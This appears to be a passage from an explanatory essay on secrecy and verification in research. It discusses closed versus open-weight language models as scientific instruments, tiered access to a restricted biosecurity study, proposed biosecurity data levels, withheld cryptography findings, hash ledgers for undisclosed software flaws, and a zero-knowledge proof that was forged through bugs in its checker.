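### When the secret thing is the instrument

In the cases discussed so far, outsiders could examine a secret model's result separately from the model. But researchers often study the model itself or use it as a measuring instrument. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues examine what scientists can conclude from such studies. They compare closed models, where researchers can only submit text and read the text that comes back, with open-weight models, which researchers can download and run themselves.

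They identify three problems with closed models:

1. **Versions.** Companies change their models, sometimes without announcing it, and retire old ones. In one study, GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores on recognizing prime numbers changed by up to 60% between March and June 2023. Nobody can repeat the GPT-3.5 part, because both versions are gone.
2. **Credit.** A commercial chatbot is more than a language model. It may include hidden instructions, a web search, a calculator and filters that alter the answers. A good score in arithmetic could belong to the calculator.
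3. **Missing information.** A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, but closed models generally reveal only the text they choose. A doctor who wants to know how confident a model is in a diagnosis needs the probabilities. Asking the chatbot how sure it is doesn't help much, because its answer need not match them.

Suppose researchers test a commercial chatbot on the 900 X-rays from the earlier example, and it gets 810 right. Six months later, another team repeats the test and gets 765. The fall from 90% to 85% is unlikely to be due to chance. The second team can't tell whether the first made a mistake, the company changed the model, or the company changed only the hidden instructions. With downloaded weights, the second team could run the same model again and rule out the last two explanations.

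How much this matters depends on what the researchers want to conclude.

| Aim | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Produce an answer that others can check | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Measure how well a model performs | Only if the version problem is solved | Sufficient |
| Compare models | Only if the credit problem is solved too | Sufficient |
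| Explain a model's behavior from its answers | Only if all three problems are solved | Sufficient |
| Explain it from the model's internal workings | Not possible | Sometimes; may also need training data or code |

The second row covers Lean proofs. OpenAI's secret model can produce a reliable theorem, but the theorem is weak evidence of how the model would do on the next problem or why it succeeded. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that companies could solve the version problem by letting researchers choose an exact model version and guaranteeing access to it for a reasonable time. They knew of no company that did both and gave credible assurances.

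One objection to avoiding closed models is that they are often the best, so researchers who use only open ones study second-rate systems. Michaelov and colleagues answer that reported performance alone is not a good reason to choose a closed model, because comparisons between closed and open models are unreliable. Their argument goes too far when the gap is very large. Hidden instructions or a calculator might explain a difference of a few points, but are unlikely to explain why one system proves hundreds of new theorems and another proves none. Michaelov and colleagues concede that if versions were stable, researchers could compare closed systems as complete products, though without knowing why one does better.

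Cost is another objection, since large open-weight models need expensive hardware. But hosting services now run them cheaply, and publicly funded projects in the United States and Europe give researchers access to the models' internal workings. A closed model is still sometimes the right choice. Researchers studying how chatbots affect the public, for example, should test the ones people use.

Michaelov and colleagues recommend using open-weight models where possible, though even these may have seen the test questions in training. Authors who can't use them should explain why, report the approximate version and date of each test, and limit their conclusions accordingly. Reviewers should treat a failure to do so as grounds for rejection.

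Their framework concerns claims about models, and a study that uses a model to measure something else is easier to defend. When Coakley's team had a language model read AI papers, for example, the result depended on how well its labels matched the ones people gave a sample of the papers, not on how the model works. If a company retires such a model, another team can test a replacement on the same sample, provided the researchers have published the human labels.

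## When is there a good reason to withhold, and how can it be done openly?

Researchers who study a closed model have to accept someone else's secrecy, but those who withhold something themselves need a reason. Journals and integrity codes broadly accept withholding when publishing would endanger the public, expose patients' private information, or violate the rights of whoever owns the material. They disagree about whether commercial advantage is a good enough reason. Whatever the reason, authors must say that they left something out and give readers the best substitute they can.

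### What authors still owe the reader

Privacy is the easiest case, because others can check a result without having their own copy of patients' records. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes secure research environments such as OpenSAFELY in England, where approved researchers send their code to the data and only results that have passed a privacy check can leave. Some of these environments publish a log of every job that researchers run on real data. If a hospital kept the 900 X-rays on such a system, an outside researcher could test the program on them and learn that it got 810 right without seeing an image. Researchers who cite privacy should therefore give readers their code and a way to apply for access to the data. They can often also publish each patient's prediction next to the correct answer, as critics asked Google to do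 for its breast-cancer model.

Authors who use someone else's data usually can't publish them, but the owner may agree to vetted access. SOMAR, a social media archive at the University of Michigan, provides access to data from Meta's platforms, including data from a study of the 2020 US election. Applicants describe their project and team, and those who are accepted analyze the election data inside a closed online environment. Authors should tell readers who owns the data and the conditions of access. If a contract forbids naming the owner, as in some economics papers about companies, they should at least tell the editor.

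Commercial advantage is a controversial reason to withhold because the authors profit from the secrecy. *Nature* tolerated it for AlphaFold 3, and NeurIPS accepts it if readers have some other way to check the result. A company that withholds for commercial reasons should say so and claim no more than those checks can support. OpenAI's GPT-4 report cited competition and safety together, so readers couldn't tell which reason applied to each omission.

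Danger to the public is the strongest reason for secrecy and the easiest to abuse, because proving the danger to readers would mean showing them the dangerous material. Authors who withhold material for this reason should warn the people who can fix the problem and let someone independent check the work. Where possible, they should also say what would end the secrecy, such as most users having installed a fix.

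### How Science published a study with restricted files

Companies that make DNA to order screen the orders for dangerous sequences. In 2023 a team led by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, found a weakness in the screening software. The researchers kept it confidential and spent ten months working on repairs with DNA suppliers, biosecurity organizations and others. They published only after suppliers had widely adopted the repairs, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*.

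The team also consulted government agencies and biosecurity experts about how much to publish. Some wanted everything released so the work could be reproduced, while others urged restraint. *Science* rejected the first version because its description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study, The Tech reports in *Preventing the next bioweapon*. Horvitz wasn't surprised, because the team had been trying to stop the wrong people from reproducing it.

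*Science* could have given up on reproducibility and printed the vague version. Instead, the journal accepted tiered access, which means releasing sensitive material in steps to people whose identity and purpose somebody has checked. A nonprofit called the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) runs the system:

1. A researcher applies to IBBIS, giving their identity, affiliation and intended use of the material.
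2. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research.
3. An approved applicant signs an agreement, which includes a promise of confidentiality.
4. IBBIS releases files from the appropriate tier. The tiers range from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software.

Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the program permanently. The rules allow IBBIS to declassify material when the risk falls, and another organization would take over if IBBIS closed. As far as Microsoft knows, no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed such a system before.

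The main advantage for readers is that the authors don't decide who may check their work. Ordinarily, authors who promise data on request can ignore the requests. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* describes a more restrictive precedent from a few years earlier, when researchers who had used AI to design toxic molecules published a warning but withheld the structures, so readers had to trust their account.

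The arrangement has weaknesses too. Microsoft funds the organization that controls access to Microsoft's own study, although an endowment gives a donor less influence than a grant renewed each year. A researcher who found a mistake in the restricted files might not be free to explain it in public. Microsoft's account also doesn't include how many people have applied, how many the committee has refused, or how long decisions take. Publishing these figures would reveal nothing dangerous and would help readers judge whether outsiders can get access in practice.

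### Biosecurity data levels

Bloomfield, Black, Crook and others want to make such restrictions a general rule for a narrow class of data. In a policy article in *Science* in February 2026, they proposed sorting biological data into five biosecurity data levels, according to how much it could help an AI model acquire dangerous abilities.

Level 0 would place no restrictions on the vast majority of biological data. Levels 1 to 4 would cover data on viruses, from general data on their genomes and proteins to data on what makes potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known strains. Controls would become stricter at each level. For the most sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues propose secure environments like those used for health records, where researchers could train a model but not take its weights away. The rules would apply only to new data, and governments would lift them for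 any pathogen causing a major outbreak.

The proposal assumes that a model can't easily acquire a dangerous ability without the relevant data, and there is some evidence for this. ESM3, a model that generates proteins, did noticeably worse on tests about viruses after its developers excluded viral proteins from its training data. Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, also did poorly on tasks about human viruses after its developers left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. When some of the people who made the proposal trained Evo 2 further on the missing kind of data, its predictions about human viruses improved.

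These tests measured prediction, which is only part of what someone would need to cause harm. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the evidence as early and their levels as preliminary. They also acknowledge that several models use genetic sequences alone to predict how well viruses will thrive. If models can generally learn enough from sequences, restricting laboratory measurements, as the upper levels do, would achieve less than the researchers hope.

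Cost is a serious objection, because training a large model in a secure environment may require special computing clusters, and many academic researchers lack the hardware for some of the proposed protections. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by an academic at the University of Virginia, raises a related problem with a companion proposal to restrict access to the AI tools themselves. Universities took years to start rewarding open software in promotion decisions, and most promotion committees still wouldn't give similar credit for a restricted release. A laboratory that restricted its model would have to pay to host it and would receive little recognition.

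Gatekeeping can also block legitimate research when automatic systems wrongly flag users as suspicious, and it can slow the data sharing that scientists need during an outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues answer that the levels should be narrow and clear, and that rules written in a hurry after a scare would probably be worse. They also argue that controlling the riskiest data could make it safer to publish models, since it would be harder to retrain a model for harm without that data. Someone checking the work would then lose access to some of the training data but might gain access to the model's weights.

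### The cryptography findings of late 2026

Anthropic treated two sets of findings about cryptography, the mathematics that protects banking and private messages, in nearly opposite ways.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, which relies on puzzles about grids of points in many dimensions. Engineers are adopting it because they expect it to withstand quantum computers. Ben-Sasson (2026) explains in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* that the new algorithm applies to these newer puzzles, not the ones in general use. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), by the Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser, adds that attacking today's systems would take an astronomically powerful quantum computer, and that the method works only on lattices with certain regular structures. Anthropic released proofs that Lean can check, according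 to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods, the exact dates of discovery, and the names of the affected algorithms. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new American standards for encryption that can resist quantum computers.

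It makes sense to publish an attack that needs a machine that doesn't exist and to withhold weaknesses in systems that people use every day. The companies said they had left the weaknesses out and told a government that could warn others. Readers can't check the claim, but US authorities, who had received the reports, gave it some support on December 2. They urged a faster move to the new standards and said they saw no immediate and widespread threat.

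#### The reported request for a pause

The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly wanted a pause in research as well as secrecy. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the New York Times reported that the agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported that the government had asked for a pause, but found it unclear whether all the companies had complied. He wrote that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. The joint statement announced no pause. The NSA has since denied that it is slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

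Goldwasser supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, since engineers need time to respond. But she opposes slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a code because many people have spent years trying to break it, and she doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If American companies stop looking for weaknesses, others may still find them. (She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as her article discloses.)

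Her argument depends on how close other groups are. If Anthropic and OpenAI were years ahead of everyone else, a pause could give the world time to replace vulnerable systems, and nobody could steal results that were never produced. But two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that others could too, although the public doesn't know whether the two found the same ones.

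### Proving possession with a hash

Anthropic and OpenAI could have given readers a little more at almost no risk by publishing a hash of a document describing the weaknesses. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. One such formula, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters, which begin with 2cf24dba for "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". Anyone who has the file can compute its hash, but there is no known practical way to recover a file from its hash or to make two files with the same hash.

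Authors can use a hash to prove later that they had a result:

1. They write the result in a file and add a long random number.
2. They compute the file's hash and publish it somewhere they can't quietly change it.
3. When the danger has passed, they publish the file.
4. Readers compute the hash themselves. If it matches, the authors had the file when they published the hash.

The random number prevents readers from guessing what is in the file. If the X-ray researchers hashed a file containing only "average 87%", a reader could hash the same phrase with every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and find the one that matched.

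Anthropic has used hashes when withholding details of software flaws. In April 2026 it announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, and that maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of them. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published hashes of documents about some of the unfixed flaws and promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the affected party.

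Anthropic (2026) now keeps a public ledger of hashes, which had 7,349 entries on November 2. Each hash is computed from a file that describes a software flaw and how to reproduce it, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*. At first an entry shows only the hash and a date. After Anthropic reports the flaw to the software's maintainers, the entry also shows how severe the flaw is. When the disclosure period ends, the entry names the affected software, and readers can download the file and compare its hash with the published one.

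Until Anthropic releases the files, the hashes prove nothing about the files' contents. Carlini and colleagues concede that the files "could be empty". The dates are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or first listed the hash. Proof of timing requires an independent copy of the ledger from that day.

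A company could also report selectively, by hashing a hundred guesses and later revealing only the one that turned out to be right. Anthropic's ledger makes this harder because entries stay on the list even if the company withdraws them, so readers can count the ones it never explained. The security company VulnCheck called the ledger a meaningful first step, but wrote that its value depends on whether Anthropic publishes the details on time.

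For now, the best evidence that the flaws are real comes from people who have seen them. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of the findings and confirmed about 94%, though Anthropic had engaged the firms. By November 2, maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

### Proving a claim without revealing the evidence

A zero-knowledge proof goes further than a hash because it can show that a secret file does what its owner claims. Suppose you want to convince a color-blind friend that two balls that look identical to him are different colors. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or not, shows them again, and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same color, you would have to guess, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball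 is which color.

Google used a similar, computerized trick in March 2026. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) announced that a future quantum computer could break the encryption behind most cryptocurrencies with about a twentieth of the physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) that earlier estimates required. They withheld the circuits, the step-by-step instructions for the attack. But they wanted outsiders to be able to check their claim, because they worried that unsupported claims could damage public confidence in cryptocurrencies.

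Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains how the proof works:

1. Google published a program that simulates a circuit on an ordinary computer.
2. Google ran the program with its secret circuit as the input, inside software that generates a proof of each step.
3. The program tested the circuit on 9,024 random inputs and would have stopped if any answer had been wrong.
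4. The program also counted the circuit's qubits and operations and confirmed that they were below stated limits.
5. The software produced a short proof that the program had finished successfully, which anyone can check without seeing the circuit.

The random tests provide strong evidence. A circuit that gave wrong answers for one input in a thousand would pass all 9,024 tests only about once in 8,300 tries. The tests could miss rarer errors, but an attack of this kind can tolerate a few.

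Even so, the proof covers only part of Google's claim. The circuit performs one calculation that the full attack repeats many times. Google's estimate that the attack would take minutes also depends on assumptions about future hardware.

#### A forged proof

A participant in the online discussion *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* said the proof was arguably stronger than peer review for this type of claim. Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits then produced a proof that passed Google's checks and appeared to describe a far better circuit.

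| | Google, fewest gates | Google, fewest qubits | Forged proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17 million | 17 million | 8.3 million |
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates (costly operations) | 2.1 million | 2.7 million | 0 |

Ryan had found bugs in Google's program, not a breakthrough in quantum computing. The bugs let the program miscount operations and accept steps that no quantum computer can perform. His circuit actually used almost six million Toffoli gates. Google fixed the bugs, and its own scientific claims remained valid.

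Readers no longer had to trust experts who had seen the circuit, but they did have to trust Google's checking program, the compiler and the proof software. Ryan could find the bugs only because Google had published the program with good instructions. A company that also kept its checking program secret would be asking readers for much more trust.

#### How long the secret lasted

The secret lasted about two months. On June 1, Gidney (2026) reported in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, had published circuits that need similar resources. Schrottenloher had worked out the main ideas from Google's earlier papers. His work also gave readers a design they can inspect and improve, which Google's proof could not.

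Craig Gidney, who helped write Google's paper, now thinks that proofs of this kind are the wrong way to share such research. Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Criminals also learn whom to threaten. "We should just publish openly," he concluded. Willison similarly worries that a rumor of an unpublished result may be enough for others to set their AI agents searching for it.

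Gidney's conclusion fits his own case better than some others. Two months of secrecy did little for people who need years to replace their encryption, but it can be enough to repair software or, as with DNA screening, to fix part of the problem. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found are harder to handle. The companies plan to replace the vulnerable encryption in their own systems by mid-2027, and many other organizations will probably take longer. By then, someone else may have found the same weaknesses.
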